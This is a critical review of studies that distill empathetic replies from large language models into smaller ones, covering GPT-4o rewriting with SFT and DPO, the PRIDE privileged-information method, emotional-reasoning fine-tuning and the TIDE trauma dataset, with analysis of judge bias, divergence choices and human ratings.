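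*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and reported that it matched or beat existing approaches while needing almost no tuning of settings. Xie and colleagues call this step reinforcement learning with human feedback, although DPO involves no reinforcement learning and one of their datasets contains no human feedback. Each step ran for three passes through the data on one NVIDIA 4090, a gaming card, so others could repeat the experiment cheaply.

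### Three sources of replies

The simplest training data comes from direct distillation, which uses the four models' replies as Welivita and Pu collected them. Xie and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-3.1-8B with GPT-4o as the judge. SFT on any one model's data beat the untuned student, but adding DPO had uneven effects. The larger, combined dataset gave the best result after both SFT and DPO, though after SFT alone it did worse than some of the single-model datasets.

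In the other two sources, GPT-4o rewrites an existing reply. A "naive" prompt asks it to make the reply more empathetic, in 28 words on average and 97 at most, while keeping the original meaning, intention and emotion. Six targeted prompts add a strategy and the relevant definitions from psychology. Three of them each target one dimension of empathy (cognitive, affective or compassionate), and a fourth targets all three at once. The fifth applies the three single-dimension prompts in sequence, feeding each result into the next call. The sixth tells GPT-4o to identify the dimension the reply lacks most and improve it.

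In the first of these sources, GPT-4o rewrites the human replies. The paper doesn't include a rewrite of the taco reply, so these examples are invented. The cognitive prompt might produce "Not the tacos! You'd been looking forward to them, and it happened where everyone could see," and the compassionate prompt "Not the tacos! That's miserable when you're hungry. Would they replace them if you went back in?" The original human reply scored 1, so it would become the rejected reply in a DPO pair, and the rewrite would become the preferred one. The human scores still determine which messages are used for SFT and which for DPO, but nobody scored the rewrites.

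GPT-4o can also write the first draft. It answers the taco message using Welivita and Pu's prompt, then revises its answer with one of the seven prompts. Because no people are involved, there are no scores to sort by, so Xie and colleagues reused the proportions of SFT and DPO data from the human-reply version. If the taco message fell in the SFT portion, the student would learn to copy both drafts. If it fell in the DPO portion, the student would learn to prefer the second draft. The method assumes that GPT-4o's revision is always an improvement.

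### Results against the untuned students

The table gives win rates for LLaMA-3.1-8B, the percentage of messages on which GPT-4o judged the tuned student more empathetic than the untuned one.

| Rewriting prompt | Human replies rewritten: SFT | Human replies rewritten: SFT, then DPO | GPT-4o replies rewritten: SFT | GPT-4o replies rewritten: SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 56.4 | 64.8 | 62.4 | 73.6 |
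| Cognitive | 63.2 | 80.4 | 72.8 | 80.8 |
| Affective | 71.2 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| Compassionate | 75.2 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 81.6 |
| All three at once | 73.2 | 77.6 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| In sequence | 69.2 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| Most lacking | 66.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 89.6 |

The best result is 92.8%, from GPT-4o replies that GPT-4o had revised on all three dimensions at once.

Xie and colleagues don't state how many test messages they used, but the percentages indicate 250. The full results contain 112 win rates across both students and both judges, and every one is a multiple of 0.4%, which is one win in 250. With 500 comparisons, about half the rates should have been odd multiples of 0.2%, and none is. In the opening comparison, GPT-4o's 98.4% and untuned Mistral's 1.2% add up to 99.6%, which also fits 250 if one comparison was a tie or its verdict was lost.

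For 250 comparisons, a rough 95% interval around a win rate $w$ is

$$w \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{250}}$$

The formula gives a range of about 90% to 96% for the best student's 92.8%, and about 50% to 63% for the weakest student's 56.4%. Naive rewriting of human replies followed by SFT may therefore have had almost no benefit, as judged by GPT-4o. The formula doesn't work for rates close to 100%, but even Mistral's 250 wins out of 250 in one condition are compatible with a true win rate just under 99%.

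The intervals cover only the uncertainty from which messages were in the test. Xie and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unknown how much the figures would change if they trained the same student again. Also, 92.8% is the highest of 28 results for this student and judge, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be a little too high. The prompt that targets the most lacking dimension reached 89.6%, which is too close to 92.8% to tell which prompt is better.

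Two patterns are more reliable because they recur across the table. DPO raised the win rate in all 14 comparisons with SFT alone, by about 7 points on average when starting from human replies and 9 when starting from GPT-4o's. Starting from GPT-4o's replies beat starting from human ones in 13 of 14 comparisons. Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's drafts were better to begin with, or that GPT-4o finds its own drafts easier to improve. A simpler possible explanation is that the data built from GPT-4o's replies contains no human writing, so the student ends up closer to the style of GPT-4o, which is also the judge.

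Revising the dimensions in sequence did poorly, even though it used three calls and the other prompts used one. It did even worse with Mistral, where adding DPO on GPT-4o replies lowered the win rate from 92.4% to 83.6%. Perhaps each revision had to cut something the previous one had added, because all three had the same word limit, but Xie and colleagues didn't test this.

It is harder to establish how much the definitions of empathy contributed. In the abstract, Xie and colleagues credit the targeted prompts with an improvement of more than 10 points over "basic direct prompting". Direct distillation isn't a clean baseline for that comparison because it used four older teachers, so both the prompt and the teacher changed. The natural control would have been a student trained on GPT-4o's unrevised replies alone, which they never tested. The naive prompt is a fairer baseline, since GPT-4o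 does the rewriting in both cases. In the last column of the table, the six targeted prompts average about 10 points above it but range from 3 points below to 19 above, so the definitions probably helped, though not in every form.

The size of the improvement also depends on which untuned models the students were compared with. Meta and Mistral each publish a raw version of these models, trained only to continue text, and an "Instruct" version, trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Xie and colleagues call their students base models and give their names without "Instruct". If these were the raw versions, some of the improvement came from learning to answer a message at all, which any decent set of dialogues would have taught. But GPT-4o preferred the untuned LLaMA in 44% of comparisons with the weakest tuned student, so the untuned replies can't have been mostly gibberish.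 Comparing the tuned students with the Instruct versions would have shown how much of the improvement came from empathy training and how much from ordinary chat training.

### Two judges, two sizes of effect

The tuned student had a higher win rate with Gemini as the judge than with GPT-4o in all 56 conditions that both judged. The difference was very large in several of them.

| Student | Training | Win rate, GPT-4o judging | Win rate, Gemini judging |
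|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Human replies, naive prompt, SFT | 56.4 | 90.0 |
| LLaMA | Human replies, naive prompt, SFT then DPO | 64.8 | 98.0 |
| LLaMA | GPT-4o replies, all three at once, SFT then DPO | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Mistral | Human replies, naive prompt, SFT | 67.2 | 81.2 |
| Mistral | GPT-4o replies, all three at once, SFT then DPO | 97.6 | 100.0 |

In the first row, GPT-4o preferred the tuned student on 141 messages and Gemini preferred it on 225. If both judged the same replies, they must have made opposite choices on at least 84 of the 250, about a third of the test. Sampling error is far too small to explain this difference, because the interval for Gemini's figure runs from about 86% to 94%, while the upper end of GPT-4o's is 63%.

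The paper's headline win rate of "90+%" depends on which model is judging. LLaMA's win rate is at least 90% in all 28 conditions when Gemini judges, but in only one when GPT-4o does. Mistral does better with GPT-4o as the judge, passing 90% in most conditions.

GPT-4o was the less generous judge, even though it wrote or rewrote most of the training text and should have given higher scores if it favoured its own style. Xie and colleagues point out that the two judges show similar trends, and they do agree on the main result, with both putting revising GPT-4o's replies on all three dimensions at or near the top for both students. But Gemini's scores for LLaMA all fall between 90% and 99.2%, which makes it hard to tell the prompts apart. For SFT on GPT-4o replies, GPT-4o ranked the sequential prompt sixth out of seven and Gemini ranked it first.

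Part of the problem is that a win rate measures how often one reply beats another, but not by how much. If Gemini reliably picks the reply with slightly more explicit sympathy, a small change in wording could produce a win rate near 100%. GPT-4o might use different criteria, or choose almost at random when two replies are close. The paper doesn't give the judges' instructions or mention swapping the order of the two replies, a common precaution against judges favouring the first one. Without that information, it's hard to tell whether 56% or 90% is the better estimate. The experts' weak agreement with models on a single broad empathy question, described earlier, gives no reason to trust either.

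### Did the students beat their teacher?

Xie and colleagues compared the best tuned version of each student with GPT-4o itself, using Gemini as the judge. LLaMA's reply won 80.4% of the time and Mistral's won 88.0%. The intervals run from about 75% to 85% for LLaMA and from 84% to 92% for Mistral, so chance doesn't explain the results.

All three models got what the paper calls the basic direct prompt. Elsewhere, the paper uses this term for the prompt Welivita and Pu wrote, which includes the definitions of empathy. If it means the same prompt here, GPT-4o had those definitions too.

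GPT-4o answered only once in the comparison, whereas the students had trained on replies that GPT-4o had revised. Xie and colleagues don't specify which versions of the students they compared with GPT-4o, but their highest win rates come from students trained on revised replies. If they used those students, DPO had trained them to favor GPT-4o's revisions over its first drafts, and Gemini then compared their replies with new first drafts. A win rate of 80% is roughly what one would expect if Gemini usually picks the revisions and the student has learned to write like them.

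Seen this way, the result is believable and quite useful. A model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card can produce in one pass something like what GPT-4o produced in two, at least for a single short reply. This doesn't show that the student understands people better than GPT-4o does. Testing that would require comparing the student's answers with GPT-4o's revised answers, using the same revision prompt that produced the training data. Xie and colleagues report no such comparison.

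The choice of judge also favours the students. It was sensible to exclude GPT-4o, which would have been judging models it had taught, but the only judge left was Gemini, which had been more generous in every earlier comparison. The reported results also omit the length of the students' replies. Telling GPT-4o to improve replies probably makes them longer on average, and a student trained on them would learn to write longer replies too. A word limit did not prevent this sort of drift in Welivita and Pu's study, where the target was an average of 28 words but Mixtral's replies averaged 61 tokens.

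Human raters could have resolved much of this. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be affected by the judges' biases, call human evaluation essential before practical use, and promise it as an immediate follow-up. Their 2026 poster on the work contains no human ratings. It describes the same methods, reprints a chart of win rates from the 2025 paper, and repeats that the best students outperform state-of-the-art large models, although GPT-4o was no longer state of the art by then. Society for Science's *Henry Xie* (2026), a profile of the first author as a finalist in a national science competition for school students, also mentions only language models as judges. It gives the success rate as at least 90%, which for LLaMA matches Gemini's judgments but not GPT-4o's.

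Xie and colleagues also warn that a teacher's shortcomings can pass to the student. They didn't check whether the students made factual errors or agreed with users who were wrong.

### Sounding like a language model

In direct distillation and in the rewriting of human replies, every preferred reply in the DPO data comes from a model and every rejected one from a person. The student could therefore lower its loss by learning to prefer understanding to indifference, or just as well by learning to prefer text that sounds like a language model to text that sounds human.

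In the taco pair, for example, the human reply that scored 1 includes "Seriously, I can understand how frustrating that is", and GPT-4's reply that scored 3 includes "I can understand why you'd be upset". The two express understanding in nearly the same words. They differ mostly in manner. The person writes in capitals, uses five exclamation marks and trails off in dots, while GPT-4 opens with an apology and writes in complete sentences. The rater may have disliked the joking tone, but the DPO loss doesn't take the rater's reason into account. It lowers the probability of everything that sets the rejected reply apart from the preferred one.

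Lee and colleagues found that models' empathic messages have recognisable habits of punctuation, emoji use and word choice, which a student model could pick up. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* measured broader habits in replies to 1,000 Reddit posts. GPT-4o restated what the person had written in 99.3% of its replies and validated their feelings in 96.0%. In a smaller sample, between 88% and 92% of three models' replies matched a short opening pattern of restating and validating, followed by advice or information, compared with 61% of replies by people. Those replies were several times longer than the ones Xie and colleagues used, so the percentages may not apply to the shorter replies. Even so, a student rewarded for resembling the models would move towards this template.

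It would also be moving away from things that people do. The Reddit users mentioned their own experience in 68.2% of their replies, and none of the three models in the smaller sample did. Losing that habit improves a chatbot, since it has no experiences to share. But losing questions would make it worse, because a question is often the best response to someone whose trouble isn't yet clear. GPT-4 Turbo asked one in only 5.9% of its replies.

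In the data built from GPT-4o's own drafts, both replies in each pair come from GPT-4o, so DPO can't reward the student for sounding less human. Training on these pairs still raised LLaMA's win rate by about 9 points on average, which is some evidence that the judges liked something in the revisions beyond the difference between a model's prose and a person's. It may have been closer attention to the speaker's situation or just more words of sympathy, and we can't tell which from the win rates.

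Welivita and Pu's data already contained a partial remedy for the pairs that include human replies. In some conversations, the human reply scored 3 and the model's scored lower. Based on the overall totals, there should be about 350 of these for GPT-4, assuming the two scores are unrelated. Xie and colleagues put these conversations in the test set under their sorting rule. If they had used them for DPO, with the human reply as the preferred one, the student model would have trained on several hundred cases in which sounding like a language model was the wrong choice.

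## PRIDE: distilling with information the student will not have in use

Xie and colleagues trained their students on finished replies, which don't record what the writer understood about the speaker. *PRIDE*, which Jiaqiang Wu, Zhouan Zhu and Shangfei Wang published in June 2026, adds some of that understanding to the training. During training, the student gets notes about the person as well as the conversation, but in use it gets only the conversation. The notes are either an expert's comments on a counselling session or a description of the event behind a chat.

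In one counselling session, for example, a client says "I feel like I'm praying every day". An expert's analysis connects the praying with a fear of divorce. A chatbot won't have that analysis when it replies, but a student that has seen many such analyses in training might learn to make similar connections.

Notes of this kind are called privileged information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of related methods for mathematical reasoning, traces the idea to 2009. The central difficulty, according to *MASS* (2026), is whether what a model learns with the extra information still works without it.

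### What the notes contain

For EmpatheticDialogues, the notes are the descriptions that speakers wrote before each conversation and that listeners never saw. For MEDIC, a Chinese dataset of 771 counselling clips, they are comments on the sessions by expert supervisors. *Empathy Level Prediction in Multi-Modal Scenario with Supervisory Documentation Assistance* (Xiao and Wang, 2025) prints several of these comments, which are much messier than the term "expert analysis" suggests. One supervisor speculates that some people unconsciously equate exploiting others with murder, digresses about smartphones, and ends with "Let's continue watching the video."

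Some of the expert's comments are about the counsellor. In one, the expert quotes the counsellor's reply word for word and criticises it for not responding to the client's fear. If PRIDE uses the same text, the student is being trained to write the reply quoted in the comment. It could lower its training loss by copying the quotation, which it can't do once the comments are removed. It would also be learning to imitate a reply that the expert had criticised.

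Still, the comments contain usable information. When Xiao and Wang used the comments' topics to help train a model that detects empathy, its accuracy rose by 3 to 4 percentage points on each of three labels. With a fifth of the clips held out for testing, that gain is only five or six clips per label. Xiao and Wang describe the MEDIC sessions as authentic, but Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MOCC-R1*, list MEDIC as role-play.

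### Keeping the notes separate from the conversation

The teachers are open models of 7 or 12 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on the same two datasets. A prompt instructs the teacher to describe the speaker's feelings and situation before replying. For the praying client, it might first write that the person is anxious and fears for their marriage.

The simplest way to give the student the notes would be to paste them in front of the conversation. PRIDE keeps them apart, using a change to the student's attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens. For each token, attention compares a query vector with the key vectors of other tokens, then takes a weighted average of their value vectors. PRIDE does this once over the dialogue $D$ and once over the privileged notes $P$:

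$$A_D = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_D K_D^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_D \qquad A_P = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_D K_P^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_P$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is their dimension. Both lines use queries from the dialogue, so $A_P$ contains whatever in the notes is relevant to the current point in the conversation. A gate $g$ then mixes the two results:

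$$A = g \odot A_D + (1-g) \odot A_P, \qquad g = \text{sigmoid}(W_g A_D)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $W_g$ is a matrix of learned weights. Suppose one entry of $A_D$ is 2, the matching entry of $A_P$ is 5, and the gate for that entry is 0.7. The mixed value is $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 5 = 2.9$. When the student is in use, it has no notes, so $A_P$ is zero and the value falls to $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$.

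The gate can't switch to the dialogue when the notes disappear, because its formula contains only $A_D$. The student therefore has to learn to work with the reduced signal. PRIDE trains it for this by masking the notes at random, setting their keys and values to zero in some training steps, so that the student can't copy from them and has to find clues in the conversation itself.

### Matching hidden states

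PRIDE also compares the teacher's and student's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, at the middle and last layers. This requires access to the teacher's internals, so the teacher can't be a closed model such as GPT-4o. This kind of matching is common for older models that only encode text but less widespread for large language models, according to *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024).

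The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two collections of points:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(t,t')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(t,s)]$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are teacher states, $s$ and $s'$ are student states, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs. The kernel $k$ measures how close two points are, equaling 1 when they are identical and approaching 0 as they move apart. If the two models' vectors differ in length, a learned linear map first brings them to the same length.

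As a toy example, suppose each state is a single number, the teacher puts a message about grief at 0 and one about anger at 2, and the kernel is $k(u,v) = e^{-(u-v)^2/2}$. A student that puts both messages at 0 no longer distinguishes them, and its loss is 0.43. A student that puts grief at 2 and anger at 0 has swapped them, yet its loss is zero, because MMD compares the two sets of states without matching them by message. Other parts of the training have to prevent such a swap. PRIDE adds three more losses, one for imitating the human reply, one for recognising the speaker's emotion, and one for matching the teacher's token probabilities.

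### Forward and reverse divergence

The token-level loss introduced earlier is, apart from a constant, the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student. PRIDE uses the reverse. With $q_k$ as the teacher's probability for option $k$ and $p_k$ as the student's:

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k} \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Both formulas are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. A small student usually can't, so the choice between them matters because they penalise different mistakes. In the invented example below, the teacher is responding to the client who prays every day. It usually either names a likely fear or asks a question, and almost never gives a stock condolence.

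| | Names a fear | "I'm sorry to hear that" | Asks what the prayers are for | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Student B | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Forward divergence is lower for student A. Student B's penalty comes mostly from asking the question only 8% of the time, while the teacher asks it 49% of the time. That term adds $0.49 \ln(0.49/0.08) = 0.89$, and the term for naming a fear brings the total down to 0.59. Reverse divergence is lower for student B, because student A gives the stock condolence 33% of the time and the teacher gives it only 2% of the time. This adds $0.33 \ln(0.33/0.02) = 0.94$ to student A's reverse divergence, and the other terms reduce the total to 0.68.

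Wu, Zhu and Wang suspect that empathy requires "a clear stance rather than a vague one". They think forward divergence makes a student average the teacher's distinct replies into a general one, while reverse divergence makes it concentrate on one of them.

This works only if the teacher rarely gives stock replies. If "I'm sorry to hear that" were the teacher's most common opening, reverse divergence would push the student towards it. That is a real possibility, because large models consistently restate and validate what people tell them.

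The masking complicates the argument further. Suppose the notes show that half the people who say they pray every day fear for their marriage, and the other half have a sick parent. With the notes, the teacher names the right fear 90% of the time, gives the condolence 8% of the time and names the wrong fear 2% of the time. A student without the notes has to answer both groups in the same way. Under forward divergence its best answer is the plain average of the teacher's two distributions, a general result that *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves. Under reverse divergence it is proportional to their geometric mean:

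$$p_{\text{forward}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_1 + q_2) \qquad p_{\text{reverse}} \propto \sqrt{q_1 q_2}$$

The forward student names each fear 46% of the time and gives the condolence 8% of the time, compared with 39% and 23% for the reverse student. Reverse divergence penalizes naming the marriage because a teacher that has read about a sick parent gives that reply a probability of only 2%. In this example, reverse divergence makes the student more generic, contrary to PRIDE's argument. The calculation assumes that the teacher keeps the notes when the student loses them and that the student is flexible enough to reach the best answer.

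Wu, Zhu and Wang compared the two divergences, and reverse divergence did better. When they switched to forward divergence, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's Distinct-2 diversity score on MEDIC fell from 31.72% to 27.85%. This seems to contradict the usual description, found for instance in *KDFP* (2026), that forward divergence produces diverse students and reverse divergence produces specific ones that may lack diversity. But the description may concern variety in the replies to a single message, while Distinct-2 mostly measures variety across messages. A student that always gives the same reply to the praying client, and a very different one to a client who has lost a job, shows no variety on either message but plenty across the test set.

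Reverse divergence often works better for distilling language models, and *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) attributes this to large vocabularies and students much smaller than their teachers. But Robert and Qader report that forward divergence gave the strongest gains when a model taught itself mathematics using hidden solutions.

### Results: the notes matter most

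GPT-4o scored replies for empathy from 1 to 5. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student and its 7-billion-parameter teacher.

| Training | MEDIC | EmpatheticDialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text (sequence-level distillation) | 3.38 | 3.40 |
| Teacher's probabilities (token-level distillation) | 3.40 | 3.41 |
| PRIDE without the notes | 3.48 | 3.62 |
| Human replies (SFT) | 3.51 | 3.65 |
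| Student's own replies, written with the notes | 3.61 | 3.60 |
| PRIDE | 3.73 | 3.79 |
| Teacher | 3.69 | 3.75 |

Both kinds of plain distillation did worse than SFT on human replies for all four students on both datasets. Xie and colleagues had good reason to expect the opposite, since raters had preferred GPT-4's replies to the crowdworkers'. The teacher here is a much smaller model that was itself trained on the human replies, so a student that copies its text learns from an imitation of the replies the SFT student learns from directly. That can't fully explain the result, because the teacher's own replies scored 3.69. Perhaps the students were too small to copy them well, or perhaps the plain methods needed more careful tuning, in which case PRIDE's lead over them is partly an artefact.

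PRIDE without the notes scored slightly below SFT in all eight comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.04 points. The gate, the hidden-state matching and the reverse divergence therefore improved on SFT only when combined with the notes. The notes also helped on MEDIC without a larger teacher. The Qwen student scored 3.61 there after training on replies it had written itself with access to the notes, which gave it nearly half of PRIDE's gain over SFT.

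Wu, Zhu and Wang also removed or replaced one component at a time. These are the results for the Qwen student on MEDIC.

| Version | Empathy | Emotion recognition (%) | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRIDE | 3.73 | 69.2 | 31.7 |
| Notes pasted into the conversation, no gate | 3.67 | 64.2 | 30.5 |
| No emotion classifier | 3.65 | 65.6 | 30.9 |
| Forward divergence | 3.62 | 66.4 | 27.9 |
| No hidden-state matching | 3.54 | 64.0 | 25.2 |
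| No divergence loss | 3.50 | 63.5 | 24.1 |

Without the divergence loss, the student did no better than SFT even though it had the notes, so PRIDE's gain depends on having both the notes and a teacher to imitate closely. The separate attention for the notes, the most elaborate part of the design, added only 0.06 to the empathy score compared with pasting them in.

Emotion recognition is a poor measure of reply quality. *PRIDE* treats it as a sign of affective empathy, but the version with pasted notes scored higher on empathy than the forward-divergence version despite recognising emotions less accurately. The same happened on EmpatheticDialogues.

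### Does the student surpass its teacher?

The claim that a student can surpass its teacher rests on small differences. The Qwen student scores 0.04 higher than its teacher on empathy on both datasets. On MEDIC it scores lower by 0.01 on coherence, 0.11 on how informative its replies are, and nearly 8 points on Distinct-2. Its emotion recognition is 1.9 points better, a difference of only about three clips if the test set was again a fifth of the clips.

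The comparison was also uneven. The student had trained with the notes through a mechanism designed to cope with losing them, while the teacher's notes were pasted into its input and it had none at test time. Wu, Zhu and Wang acknowledge that the result doesn't show the smaller architecture to be better, and they interpret it as evidence for the training method. A fairer comparison would use a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the same gate and masking. I expect that model would beat the student, and the experiment would be easy to run.

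PRIDE has human ratings, which Xie and colleagues' student models lack. Eleven researchers with master's degrees in psychology judged a sample of 400 pairs of replies, with moderate agreement. PRIDE won 44.5% of its comparisons with the teacher, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the other 55.5% split between ties and losses. The student won more often than it lost only if more than 11% of the comparisons were ties. Raters could declare a tie but were encouraged to choose a winner, which would have kept ties down. The result does support the claim that the student was roughly competitive with a model more than twice its size.

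Any distillation method would save memory and time, because those savings come from using a smaller model. The methods should instead be compared by how much empathy the model retains at each size. The empathy scores below are for MEDIC.

| Student | Empathy, student and teacher | Memory in GB, student and teacher | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 3.73 and 3.69 | 7.1 and 15.2 | 2.1 times |
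| LLaVA, 2 billion | 3.69 and 3.62 | 4.9 and 14.8 | 2.9 times |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 3.78 and 3.74 | 9.2 and 23.4 | 2.8 times |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 3.49 and 3.74 | 2.8 and 23.4 | 6.1 times |

The students that score about as well as their teachers run two to three times as fast. The smallest student, the most likely to fit on a phone, scores a quarter of a point below its teacher and only 0.08 above SFT.

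### A correct guess about a stranger

The Qwen student replied to the client who prays every day, "So, you are struggling inside when you see other people getting divorced". The same model trained without the notes wrote "I'm sorry to hear that". Wu, Zhu and Wang found that the student gave high attention weight to "praying" as it produced "struggling" and "divorced", and concluded that it had internalised the expert's reasoning.

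The attention weights show a link between those words, but not that the inference is sound. Most people who pray every day aren't afraid of divorce. If clips from the same client's sessions were also in the training set, the student may have remembered the subject. Even if it hadn't, a reply that fits this client so well would bewilder someone who used similar words but whose mother is ill, while "I'm sorry to hear that" would at least do no harm. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a general version of this problem, in which a student learns to sound as certain as a teacher that had evidence the student lacks. An empathy score rewards the specific guess when it is right. To find out how often it is wrong, researchers would need to test the student on people who use similar words about different situations.

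### Training on emotional reasoning

PRIDE's teacher reasons about feelings before it replies. Sreedar, Pillay and Patade (2026) trained student models directly on that kind of reasoning in *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, played a client, a therapist and a supervisor who checked the conversation every two turns. It then turned the conversations into 3,013 multiple-choice questions, each with an explanation of the answer. A question might describe someone who has ended a long relationship and ask why they feel both relieved and guilty. The researchers checked 50 questions by hand.

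The researchers fine-tuned four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with LoRA to write the reasoning and then the answer. This is sequence-level distillation of test answers, not conversation. About 400 test questions came from EmoBench, a benchmark written by people. Half cover emotional understanding (what someone feels and why), and half cover what the researchers call emotional awareness (what to say or do about it).

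| Model | Understanding, before and after (%) | Awareness, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.5 and 15.5 | 40.5 and 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 and 21.5 | 13.0 and 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 and 29.0 | 68.0 and 68.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 19.0 and 18.0 | 56.5 and 56.5 |

The abstract gives results for the tuned Mistral, 20.5% and 60.0%, that differ from those in the table. The table is probably right, because the percentage gains in the paper's conclusion match it.

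Two models improved a great deal and two hardly changed. Llama's starting point helps explain why. It scored 13% on awareness, when guessing among the four options would get about 25%. It probably wasn't giving its answers in the required format, since failing to understand feelings wouldn't put a model that far below chance. Sreedar and colleagues say that fine-tuning made the formatting more reliable. Qwen and Gemma started well above chance on awareness and gained at most half a point. The training may have taught the weaker models emotional reasoning, but these scores don't distinguish that from learning how to take the test.

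The study didn't test how well the student writes replies. The awareness questions come closest, since some of them involve choosing the most supportive of four responses, but that is much easier than writing one. A student could correctly identify that a friend feels relieved and guilty and still reply with a platitude.

Evidence from counselling suggests this gap is wide. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write down the client's state, then a plan, then a reply. After SFT and a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only good replies, 43% of its outputs were inconsistent. Either the plan didn't follow from the conversation or, more often, the reply didn't follow the plan. In one case the plan was to explore how often a client drank, but the reply asked what would be helpful in starting therapy. About 40% of the replies that counted as high quality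 weren't supported by the plan.

A model can therefore reply well after reasoning badly, or ignore its own good reasoning when it replies. The MOCC-R1 method adds a reward for consistency, which cut inconsistent outputs to 12%. GPT-5.5 judged which outputs were inconsistent, but a clinical psychologist and two graduate students also compared the two versions on 300 cases. They found the more consistent model more helpful in 67% of comparisons and less helpful in 10%.

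## TIDE: people rate very small models trained for trauma support

People did not rate the replies from Xie and colleagues' student models. In *The Pursuit of Empathy*, BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) asked 116 people to rate replies from eight smaller models, each before and after training on replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model. Training made all eight models' text slightly more similar to Claude's, but the raters preferred the original versions a little more often than the trained ones.

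### The conversations

The training data, TIDE (Trauma-Informed Dialogue for Empathy), consists of 10,000 two-turn conversations. In each, an invented person with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) writes one message and Claude answers it. There are 500 such people, with 20 messages each. It is less clear who wrote these people's messages. A drafting note left in the published paper attributes them "potentially" to Claude as well, "pending internal confirmation". A related synthetic dataset, *Thousand Voices of Trauma*, also has 500 cases and covers ages 18 to 80 and 20 types of trauma.

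BN and colleagues want a reply to recognise the emotion, normalise the distress by telling the person that others react this way too, and offer a supportive reflection. In one conversation, someone says they had a panic attack at the grocery store and found it embarrassing. Claude calls panic attacks scary and overwhelming, adds that many people have them, and asks whether the person has learned any grounding techniques, which are exercises for bringing attention back to the present. The third part is advice phrased as a question, as in most of the replies the raters saw. Claude also recognises fear, although the person mentioned embarrassment, while an untuned Llama with one billion parameters responds to the embarrassment by writing, "It's nothing to be embarrassed about."

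A licensed psychologist who specialises in PTSD helped design the personas and write the prompts, which put validation before suggestions. The psychologist also repeatedly audited the generated dialogues for safety and tone. Most synthetic datasets get less clinical involvement, but BN and colleagues don't report how many of the 10,000 dialogues the psychologist read or how many failed.

### Similarity rose and ratings didn't

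BN and colleagues trained the student models with LoRA on 6,000 of the conversations and tested them on the other 4,000. This is sequence-level distillation, although they call it fine-tuning and leave a comparison with distillation to future work.

Their main text measure turns each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, called an embedding, and compares the student's embedding $a$ with Claude's embedding $b$:

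$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

This cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the replies have little in common. The table's last column shows on how many of the six messages raters gave the tuned version the higher average rating.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Similarity, before and after | Messages won by tuned version |
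|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 3.8 | 0.56 and 0.58 | 3 |
| Granite 3.1 | 3 | 0.57 and 0.58 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 0.55 and 0.56 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 0.57 and 0.59 | 4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 | 0.60 and 0.61 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.62 and 0.64 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.52 | 3 |

The gains in similarity are consistent but tiny, at most 0.02 when individual replies vary with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Other text statistics also moved by a few hundredths at most. One of these, the average ROUGE-L score of around 0.8, is probably wrong. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, so a score that high would make the students' replies near copies of Claude's, but one of the survey replies closest to Claude's wording scores only about 0.47 on a simple word count.

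BN and colleagues recruited 151 raters through Prolific, all US residents with English as their first language. They dropped 27 for failing an attention check, leaving early or finishing too fast, and another eight who gave nearly the same score throughout and whose scores were also far from a model judge's. Each remaining rater saw 24 screens, four for each of six messages. On each screen, they scored five replies from 1 to 5 for empathy, one from Claude and one each from the tuned and untuned versions of two other models.

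The untuned version won 26 of the 48 comparisons and the tuned version won 22. If training made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about two-thirds of the time. The result therefore neither shows that training did harm nor supports the abstract's claim that it improved perceived empathy. BN and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. They suggest that the smallest models may have overfitted to the affirming style of the synthetic data.

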